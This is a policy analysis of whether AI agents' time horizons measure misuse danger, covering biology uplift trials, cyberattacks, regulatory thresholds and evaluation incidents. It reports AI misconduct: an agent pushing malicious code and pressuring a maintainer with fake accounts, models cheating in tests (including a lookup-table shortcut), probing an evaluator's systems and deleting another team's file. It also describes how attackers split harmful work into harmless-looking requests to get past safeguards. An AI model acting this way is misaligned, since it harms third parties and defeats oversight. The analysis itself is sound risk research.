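The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each written question, so these are short tasks by METR's standards. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. AI made no clear difference on a long virology design task, where people scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which probably left less for AI to add.

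### Novices in the laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest trial of whether such advice helps people do physical laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report that 153 people with little laboratory experience took part, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet, and gave neither group protocols or training in the techniques.

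The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four participants with AI completed all three, as did five without it. The table compares this result with some results from Zhang and colleagues.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
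|---|---|---|
| Average score on questions about human pathogens | 41.3% | 10.4% |
| Average score on a DNA design task on a computer | 77.8% | 16.7% |
| People who succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| People who completed all three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

AI may still have helped despite the result in the last row. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and those who grew cells successfully did so about six days sooner than those without AI.

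Forecasters had expected a larger effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. The forecasts averaged 27% with AI and 12% without it.

One explanation is that people learn laboratory skills better by watching than by reading. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But the AI models also gave a lot of bad advice, according to *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND. It examined the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks and focused on the DNA task, in which people first had to choose the right fragments, a problem that a computer can solve.

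The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several fragments, and 27 people used the wrong ones in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong assembly method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. If all 60 had received correct advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right fragments may also have been better in the laboratory.

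Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The trial is therefore weak evidence about current models, and little other evidence exists. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares earlier studies, lists two other laboratory trials, with eight and ten participants. One found no evidence that AI helped, and the other's results tended to favour AI, but it was too small to be conclusive.

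*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Active Site's results partly support this, since more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard. But very few people in either group completed all three core tasks, and the trial did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory.

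People with some training could be a greater concern than novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university-level biology may gain more from AI because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. In Active Site's trial, prior experience did not clearly change how AI affected participants' attempts to grow cells, but none of them had much experience.

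### Why a software horizon does not measure advice

In Active Site's trial, people sustained the work themselves, spending up to 156 hours in the laboratory and sending the models an average of 23 prompts a day. A model could be very useful for answering such prompts even if it could not work alone for an hour.

A model's time horizon also depends on its scaffold, but its ability to give advice mostly does not. Without tools, an agent could not run code and would fail most of the longer tasks in METR's suite, but the same model could still answer a virologist's questions in a chat window. Conversely, a long horizon could overstate a model's ability to advise, since an agent might finish a week of software engineering and still misjudge a photograph of a failing cell culture.

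The two abilities overlap somewhat. Choosing DNA fragments is a computational problem, so a model that is better at long software tasks may well be better at this too. General progress also tends to improve both. But nobody has measured how much uplift changes as the software horizon grows, and neither of these studies can show it because participants switched between models.

GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials every six months, but warns that nobody yet knows whether they overestimate or underestimate real effects.

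### Fraud and attacks in bulk

Fraud can cause harm through many short tasks. Suppose a person needs five minutes to write a convincing fraudulent message. Under the simplified curve, an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds 92% of the time (60/65), and one with a 100-hour horizon succeeds 99.9% of the time. Making the horizon a hundred times longer therefore yields only about 8% more usable messages. By contrast, if the price of each message fell by a factor of ten, the fraudster could send ten times as many for the same money.

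Some frauds take weeks of conversation with one victim. Each reply is a short task, but the model has to remember its story and adapt it, so a longer horizon may help more. A person could instead keep notes and supply them with each request.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks with AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

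Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate was more than seven times as high. Observers suspect that attackers used AI in many of these cases, but the reports do not show how many did.

A high horizon threshold for new models would probably have done little to limit this rise, because the attackers could use cheap existing models and relied on known methods against poorly protected targets. Longer horizons may have made the attacks more persistent, since an agent that recovers from its own errors needs fewer people to restart it. The available figures cannot separate that effect from the effect of lower prices.

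### Biological design tools

A biological design tool can be dangerous without being an agent. ProteinMPNN, for example, takes the shape of a protein's backbone and proposes sequences of amino acids that should fold into it. It does not plan experiments or pursue goals, so it has no meaningful time horizon. A trained biologist could use such a tool for harm even if every general-purpose agent had a horizon of one minute.

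Some developers keep parts of their tools private to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns that this protection fails if an agent can recreate a tool from what the developer has published. An agent's time horizon on software tasks could therefore be relevant to a biological risk, because the agent would have to write and train the tool.

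*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four coding agents could rebuild three tools. Each agent had the training data, one graphics processor, 12 hours, and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's scientific paper, but no internet access. The researchers then compared each rebuilt tool with the original on one main measure of performance.

The agents did well on the two simpler tools. Claude Opus 5 scored 109.5% of the original ProteinMPNN's result on average with the full paper, and 101% with only the abstract. On a closed-source tool for designing molecules, all four agents came within about two percentage points of the original's score on average. The agents concentrated on a single measure, so a score above 100% does not mean the rebuilt tool was better overall. An average attempt cost about $13 for the molecular tool and $19 for ProteinMPNN.

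No agent clearly rebuilt the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100%, but it cheated by returning known structures from a lookup table. Opus 5's two best attempts scored about 60%, and their designs almost entirely lacked one of the two main structural elements found in natural proteins.

These results cannot go on METR's chart, because 12 hours is how long the agents ran, and nobody timed human experts on the same work. The agents may also have remembered published code for the two open tools. Muthupandiyan and colleagues supplied the training data, so a developer who keeps its data private would still have some protection. A longer software horizon would be a reason to check whether agents can rebuild a restricted tool, but it would not be evidence that the tool can cause serious harm.

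### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who delegated most of their work to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Anthropic attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

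People still chose the targets and built the framework that directed Claude. They also approved the moves from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials and the choice of data to take. Anthropic estimated that each intrusion needed perhaps four to six such decisions. Claude exaggerated some findings and invented some credentials, so the attackers had to check its work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

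Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, when its best models had a 50% horizon of about two hours. Those models would have been below a 16-hour threshold. The attackers had the skill to divide the operation and supervise it, so they did not need an agent that could run a whole intrusion.

The remaining human work still limited the size of the campaign, just as human checking limits how much AI can speed up research. If Claude's share is a share of working time, the same staff could run five to ten times as many intrusions as they could without it. An agent that did 99% of the work would allow a hundred times as many, so the last few percentage points of automation can matter more than the first 80.

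### Dividing harmful work into harmless-looking parts

Dividing the work also helped the attackers get past Claude's safeguards. They gave Claude small technical tasks that looked legitimate without the wider context, and claimed to work for a security company that was testing its clients' defences.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that this problem also arises when several models are used together. A person or a weak model divides a harmful job into parts. A strong model with good safeguards does the difficult parts that look harmless, while a weak model without safeguards does the easy parts that are plainly harmful. The combination succeeded more often than either model alone on jobs that included writing manipulative posts.

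Dividing the work can shorten the time horizon a project requires, as in the chains of steps discussed earlier. An evaluator who tests one model at a time could therefore underestimate what an attacker can do with several.

However, dividing a project into short tasks still requires someone to know which parts are needed, recognise bad results and fit the pieces together. Novices may not be able to do this, and some hard steps cannot be divided. Jones and colleagues had a weak model divide the tasks in some experiments, so expertise is not always necessary, but a weak model is less likely to manage a project that takes weeks.

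Misuse may also be harder to detect when it is split into short requests. An agent that receives a whole harmful project is more likely to recognise its purpose and refuse, and a company's monitoring software can examine the entire record. When an attacker spreads the same work over many accounts and models, no company sees all of it.

### What longer horizons would change

The objection shows that some misuse needs only a short horizon. Longer horizons could still add substantial danger, because many people who would like to carry out a complex attack cannot divide the work into short tasks or supervise it.

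An agent with a longer time horizon can replace skilled accomplices. Accomplices have to be willing to help, and any of them may later back out or go to the police. Suppose a plot needs four specialists, each with an independent 20% chance of doing either. The chance of keeping all four is then only 41% (0.8⁴). An agent that can do their work removes this obstacle, although it may refuse or its developer may notice the plot.

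The number of capable attackers would grow for the same reason. The group behind the 2025 campaign could already break into networks and used Claude to do it at a larger scale. An agent that needed only a target and a goal would be useful to people who could not have built the group's framework.

Some projects would also become possible for one person. If developing an exploit takes an expert 200 hours, an expert with ten free hours a week needs 20 weeks. An agent that could do it alone might finish in days, and its user would not need the expert's skill.

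Laboratory work would change more slowly. Scientists in Shanghai built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents plan molecular biology experiments and run the equipment in response to ordinary written requests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that the person making the request needs less practical skill. But people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, replaced its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations did not involve living cells or animals, and did not test whether novices could use the system for dangerous work.

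### Which misuse thresholds a horizon could inform

Most biological thresholds concern the help a model gives people. The table applies the distinction to several company thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum listed in May 2025, and to OpenAI's highest threshold for cyberattack.

| Threshold | Who does the long work | Could a horizon inform it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI (High): help for people without specialist expertise to create biological or chemical weapons | The person | Hardly at all |
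| Google DeepMind: help for a poorly resourced attacker with scientific protocols | The person | Hardly at all |
| Anthropic: a large boost to a state weapons programme | A team of experts | Partly, for research on computers that agents could take over |
| OpenAI (Critical, biology): the full production of a biological threat without human intervention | The AI and laboratory equipment | Yes, but it would have to be a biology horizon, which nobody has measured |
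| OpenAI (Critical, cyber): attacks on well-defended systems without human intervention | The AI | Yes, if evaluators also test attacks on defended networks |

OpenAI's Critical level for biology is the only biological threshold in the Forum's list that explicitly covers AI doing the whole job without people. A model can also meet it by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and the model's time horizon would be weak evidence of its ability to do that.

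A short horizon might support a claim that a model cannot meet one of the thresholds for autonomous work, but not a claim that it is safe as an adviser. To support the second claim, a developer needs tests of the model's answers and trials with the kinds of people in the threat model, and even these may be inconclusive. In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, as Zhang notes in the taxonomy of attackers. Opus 4.6 had a software horizon of about 12 hours, but a state programme already employs people who can work on a problem for years.

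## Economic usefulness and danger as separate quantities

A time horizon measures a model's capability in hours of skilled human work, which employers pay for. METR's tasks come mostly from paid technical fields, so a 40-hour horizon suggests that a model can do work worth about a week's salary. A regulator who used time horizon as a risk indicator would therefore be regulating models partly for their economic usefulness.

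### When value and danger rise together

Suppose a company pays w dollars for an hour of skilled work and gives an agent with a 50% horizon of h hours a task that would take a person t hours. Under the simplified curve, an attempt is worth on average

w × t × h/(h + t)

At $100 an hour and a 16-hour horizon, an attempt at an 8-hour task is worth $533 and an attempt at a 40-hour task $1,143. The value rises with task length toward a limit of w × h, or $1,600. If checking the result takes a share c of the person's time, the most an attempt can be worth falls to w × h × (1 − √c)², or $400 when c is a quarter. With or without checking, doubling the horizon doubles the upper limit on an attempt's value.

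Harm follows a different rule, because the damage D from a successful attack does not depend on how many hours the attack took. An attempt causes average damage of

D × h/(h + t)

If the harmful step would take an expert 20 minutes, doubling a model's time horizon from 16 to 32 hours raises its chance of success only from 98% to 99%. If the step would take 400 hours, the chance nearly doubles, from 3.8% to 7.4%. A longer horizon therefore raises both value and danger when the harmful work is long compared with the horizon, but it adds value with almost no extra danger when the work is short, because the danger is already close to its maximum.

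The damage that work can do also varies far more between fields than wages do. An hour of a virologist's time costs roughly as much as an hour of an accountant's, and a measure based on hours counts the two equally, even though the virologist's work could do far more damage.

### A real system in each cell

The table divides four systems at the 16-hour line used earlier.

| | Low added danger | High danger |
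|---|---|---|
| **Long horizon** | A chess engine, with a plausible horizon of years at chess | GPT-6 Astra, with a reported horizon of about a working week |
| **Short horizon** | GPT-2, with a horizon of between half a second and three seconds | Claude in the 2025 espionage campaign, with a horizon of about two hours |

OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model for almost nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse, so people have misjudged even the safest general model in the table. Claude's cell could also hold a biological design tool, which has no meaningful time horizon.

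Astra's place rests on direct evidence. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with a reviewed security design and no deliberately planted way in. With cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra completed 11 tests before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours under METR's normal scoring, so the reported horizon grew about three and a half times while the number of completed tests rose from zero to 11 of 12.

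The chess engine is the weakest example because it can do only one thing. A general-purpose agent with a long time horizon and little dangerous ability would be a better example, but one is hard to name. The models with the longest measured horizons have also been among the best at hacking.

### Conduct varies separately from ability

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Sending a tip to a website takes a person a few minutes, and almost any current agent could have done it, so a measure of ability could not have distinguished Haiku from the others.

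An incident at AISI the same month involved a much more capable model, Claude Mythos 5. AISI had asked it to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network, with safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, according to AISI (2026). No real-world harm resulted.

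AISI ran the same challenge 122 times across several models and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 runs, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. Mythos 5 therefore took such actions in 21% of its runs, compared with about 1% (1 of 79) for the other models combined. Those models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done about as well as Mythos 5 on an AISI cyber range.

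Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that everything was simulated, but with invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. These findings weaken the defence that the model thought everything was simulated. Models from other developers gave similar but less marked results.

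Conduct can improve or worsen as models become more capable. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, however, attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Across developers, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no clear relationship between capability and attempted cheating, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

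The widest range comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models in 25 scenarios and records how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that, when asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file another team was still using.

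| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order near the top is uncertain, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance. In this test the two leading models rarely cheated, while a model from Google's cheaper Flash line cheated most. A regulator who ranked models by horizon would have most closely scrutinized some of the models that cheated least.

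A low rate of cheating in one setting does not guarantee a low rate in another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The models were the same throughout, so an evaluator who tests agents one at a time could badly underestimate how often they will cheat in a team.

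METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It scores each case on overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception, and these scores do not depend on the length of the task. Both overreach and deception were present in 25 cases.

### What it costs to confuse the two

If a regulator treats usefulness as a measure of danger, some useful systems will face requirements that don't make anyone safer. For example, a few optimisation problems added almost five hours to Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. Under a 10-hour threshold, those problems could have triggered stricter biological safeguards, although they have nothing to do with pathogens.

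A threshold in hours would also reward developers for hiding useful ability. Useful ability is harder to hide than a purely dangerous skill, because customers notice what a product can do. A regulator could compare the time horizon a developer reports with its marketing.

The third drawback is that evaluators who spend time establishing whether a model has a time horizon of 35 or 45 hours have less time to examine a cheap model that cheats in half of its runs, or a specialised tool that time horizons don't cover.

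### The case that usefulness is part of the hazard

People who favour a general measure can reply that general competence makes the worst outcomes possible. To finish a week-long project, an agent has to plan, notice its own mistakes and recover from them. It would need the same skills to carry out an intrusion for a lone attacker or to evade shutdown.

For automated research, usefulness and hazard are almost the same thing. Anthropic's threshold depends partly on whether models could replace its research staff at an acceptable cost, which is much the same question an employer would ask before replacing staff with software. An agent that sustains itself outside human control must also pay for its computers, and being more employable makes it easier to earn that money through legitimate work.

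Useful systems also get more opportunities to do harm than systems nobody wants to use. Companies give them passwords, money and access to customer data, run many copies of them, and check each result less carefully as they come to trust them.

AISI points out that cheating could do more harm as models become more capable, even if the rate of cheating stays the same, because a stronger model may find shortcuts that are more damaging and harder to detect. In one misconfigured, unsolvable test, a model kept trying until it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. A model that could not write such code would simply have failed the test.

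This is a strong argument about autonomy risk and about attacks that an agent carries out alone, and the near-empty cell in the table supports it. It shows that some level of general ability is necessary for these harms, but not that it is sufficient, and it cannot explain why Mythos 5 went out of bounds so much more often than models of similar strength. The argument is weak for advice and mass production, where the tasks are short. A horizon could therefore help estimate how much an agent could do if it or its user wanted to cause harm, but not whether either would want to.

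### How well the horizon tracks usefulness

Even that argument depends on the horizon being a fair measure of usefulness, and METR warns against reading it as a list of jobs that people can hand over. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Under the simplified curve, an agent with a 16-hour horizon reaches 98% only on tasks of about 20 minutes. Doubling the horizon also does not double automation, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

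Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 gave very different impressions of the same models. OpenAI's GDPval used tasks that professionals in 44 occupations supplied from their own work, and the tasks took about seven hours on average. Other professionals compared the AI's result with a person's without knowing which was which, and they judged GPT-5's work at least as good in about 40% of comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, used 240 complete freelance projects, such as animations and architectural drawings, that took people a median of 11.5 hours. GPT-5 produced work that a client would accept on fewer than 2% of these projects, and the best agent did so on 2.5%.

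Given GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the simplified curve would predict that it succeeds on about 25% of seven-hour tasks and 17% of 11.5-hour tasks. GPT-5 scored considerably higher than predicted on GDPval and roughly a tenth of the predicted rate on the Remote Labor Index. This is partly because GDPval supplies the source files and requires one finished product, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects often involve several kinds of file and a lot of visual work.

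In later GDPval results, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 equalled or beat professionals in about 71% of comparisons in December 2025, and that GPT-5.4 did so in 83% in March 2026. METR estimated the same models' time horizons at about 6.5 and 5.7 hours. The intervals around those estimates are wide, so the fall may not be real, but a regulator tracking the horizon would have seen no increase while the models' office work clearly improved.

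METR's trials with software developers come closest to measuring usefulness in practice. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. In METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

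For the returning developers, the change is equivalent to AI becoming about 1.45 times as helpful (1.19/0.82), while the best horizons grew several times over. The true gain was probably larger, since the people who relied on AI most were reluctant to work without it. Usefulness and horizon both rose, but at very different rates. If the horizon is only loosely connected to usefulness, and usefulness only partly to danger, then the horizon is connected to danger even more loosely.

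### Weighting tasks by relevance to harm

One fix is to keep METR's method but give more weight to tasks that resemble steps in a threat model. Suppose a suite has 90 ordinary tasks and 10 that are relevant to harm. Agent A solves 80 of the ordinary tasks and 2 of the relevant ones, while agent B solves 45 and 9. With equal weights, A scores 82% and B 54%. If the relevant tasks carry half of the weight, A scores 54% and B 70%, which ranks the more worrying agent first.

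Weighting the tasks makes the estimate less precise. A standard formula for the effective number of tasks, one divided by the sum of the squared weights, gives 36 here instead of 100. METR's suite already had too few long tasks, and a weighted version would rely on even fewer. Somebody would also have to choose the weights, with little data on which tasks matter most for an attack.

Averaging across fields also lets weakness in one offset strength in another. An agent that is excellent at hacking and useless at biology could get the same score as one that is mediocre at both, though only the first can break into a hospital's network. Evaluators could avoid this by publishing a separate score for each kind of harm, but those scores would be domain-specific tests with results expressed as task length in hours.

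### Measuring uplift over existing tools

A second solution is to compare a model with what people can already get. The Frontier Model Forum describes outcome-based thresholds, where a developer lists intolerable outcomes and tests whether its model could *uniquely* enable a scenario that leads to one. A model that matches its competitors in office work and adds nothing to a weapons project would pass, whatever its time horizon. This approach addresses danger more directly than any of the other measures here.

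A limit on how much a model can increase an attacker's effectiveness may fail if each release is compared only with the one before. If each release makes an attacker 10% more effective than the last and the limit is a 20% increase, every release passes, though after ten of them the attacker is 2.6 times as effective (1.1¹⁰). OpenAI avoids this by comparing its models with the tools of 2021. But once freely available models exceed a fixed baseline, a new model can cross the threshold without making anyone more dangerous. A regulator probably needs to compare new models with both a fixed baseline and a recent one, though the laboratory trials described earlier show that even one comparison takes a lot of work.

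### Counting access and safeguards

Danger also depends on who can use a model and what safeguards limit misuse. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, and without the safety classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on safeguards and trusted access, and assesses cybersecurity misuse separately from misuse involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

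Safeguard test results are easy to misread because a low failure rate per attempt can add up to a high risk over many attempts. In Gray Swan's tests, single attempts to get help with biological weapons got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 2.9% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 6.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 96% chance against Neon. Suspending accounts after a few suspicious requests could therefore reduce the danger more than halving the success rate per attempt.

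Access and safeguards can also change quickly while a model's ability stays the same. Thieves could copy the model, its developer could open it to the public, and a tester can switch off its filters, as AISI did. A threshold that gives full credit for safeguards would need a second test with them removed, because a thief would have the model without them.

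## Time horizon and training compute as regulatory triggers

Current laws identify the most capable AI models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Like time horizon, training compute is a general measure that regulators could use to decide which models need domain-specific tests.

A developer can estimate training compute in two ways. One is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the training time. For example, 20,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The other is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens of text in the training data, and then by six, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A model with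 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data also needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The two estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre.

### What the EU, California and New York require

The European Union's *AI Act* places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes a model has them if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations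 for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. The criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, training compute or cost, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and its number of users.

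*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July but did not change the 10²⁵ threshold or Annex XIII. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

California's SB 53 covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU figure. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The strictest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Steptoe, *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*).

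New York's RAISE Act has the same 10²⁶ threshold, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The state originally also used compute to define large developers, but in March 2026 it replaced that test with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

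| Law | Models covered | Company test for the strictest duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | None | Enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2027 |

The imaginary model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations would be above the EU threshold and below the two American ones. None of the three laws sets its threshold by task duration. The EU could most easily use task duration, because the Commission can add benchmarks and indicators to the Act's criteria as the technology changes.

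### Comparing the two triggers

| Property | Training compute | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| When the result is available | Weeks before training starts | After there is an agent to test |
| Effort | A calculation from planned or recorded figures | At least one to two weeks per model |
| Who can check it | Regulators, with records from developers or cloud companies | Anyone with the model and the task suite |
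| Easiest way to evade it | Leave some of the computation out of the total | Test the model badly |
| Time for leading models to improve tenfold | 17 to 20 months | About 12 months |
| Relation to risk | Predicts general ability | Measures ability, mostly on software tasks |
| Legal certainty | A developer can usually calculate its position in advance | The result depends on the suite, the scaffold and the token budget |

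Regulators could get about four months' more warning from a training-compute trigger than from a time-horizon trigger. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify the authorities once they have settled how much computing power to use, typically three to four weeks before training. If training then takes 90 days, the regulator has almost four months to prepare for the finished model. With METR's method, the regulator would learn the model's time horizon no sooner than a week or two after training. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would slightly more than double during the four-month gap. Evaluators could narrow the gap by testing partly trained versions or by forecasting from earlier models.

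Training compute is also a more precise measure than time horizon. The compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a twofold error corresponds to about five or six months of growth. The uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon corresponded to about 13 months of growth in time horizons.

It is less clear which measure is easier to verify. A regulator can compare a developer's two compute estimates with each other and with the developer's energy use, or ask the cloud company that rented out the chips. It can also investigate a model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. However, a developer could falsify all its own figures, and the EU would need other governments' help to check data centres outside Europe, which are about three-quarters of the total. A regulator with access to a model can measure its time horizon without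 knowing where or how the developer trained it, but would still have to make sure it tested the version customers use.

Both kinds of threshold would need updates to keep singling out the leading models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ operations in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to this. Erben and colleagues had recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and focusing on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

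A horizon threshold would cover all the leading models even sooner than a compute threshold, because horizons grow faster than training compute. But a 40-hour threshold would keep roughly the same meaning if evaluators kept the task suite and their methods constant, whereas a compute threshold changes in meaning every year as developers learn to get more ability from the same number of operations.

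### How models can stay below a compute threshold

Anthropic's example of a normal year of progress includes a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, a developer could match the capabilities of a 10²⁶-operation model with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations a year later, and with less than the EU threshold of 10²⁵ after a little over two years. Developers have mostly used their efficiency gains to build larger models, so the leading models have stayed above the thresholds. But developers a few years behind could match today's leading models without reaching the thresholds.

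Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, can shorten that delay. Suppose a company trains a large model with 10²⁶ operations and uses its answers to train a small one with 5 × 10²⁴. The small model gains some of the large one's ability but stays below the EU threshold unless the regulator counts part of the large model's computation toward the small model's total.

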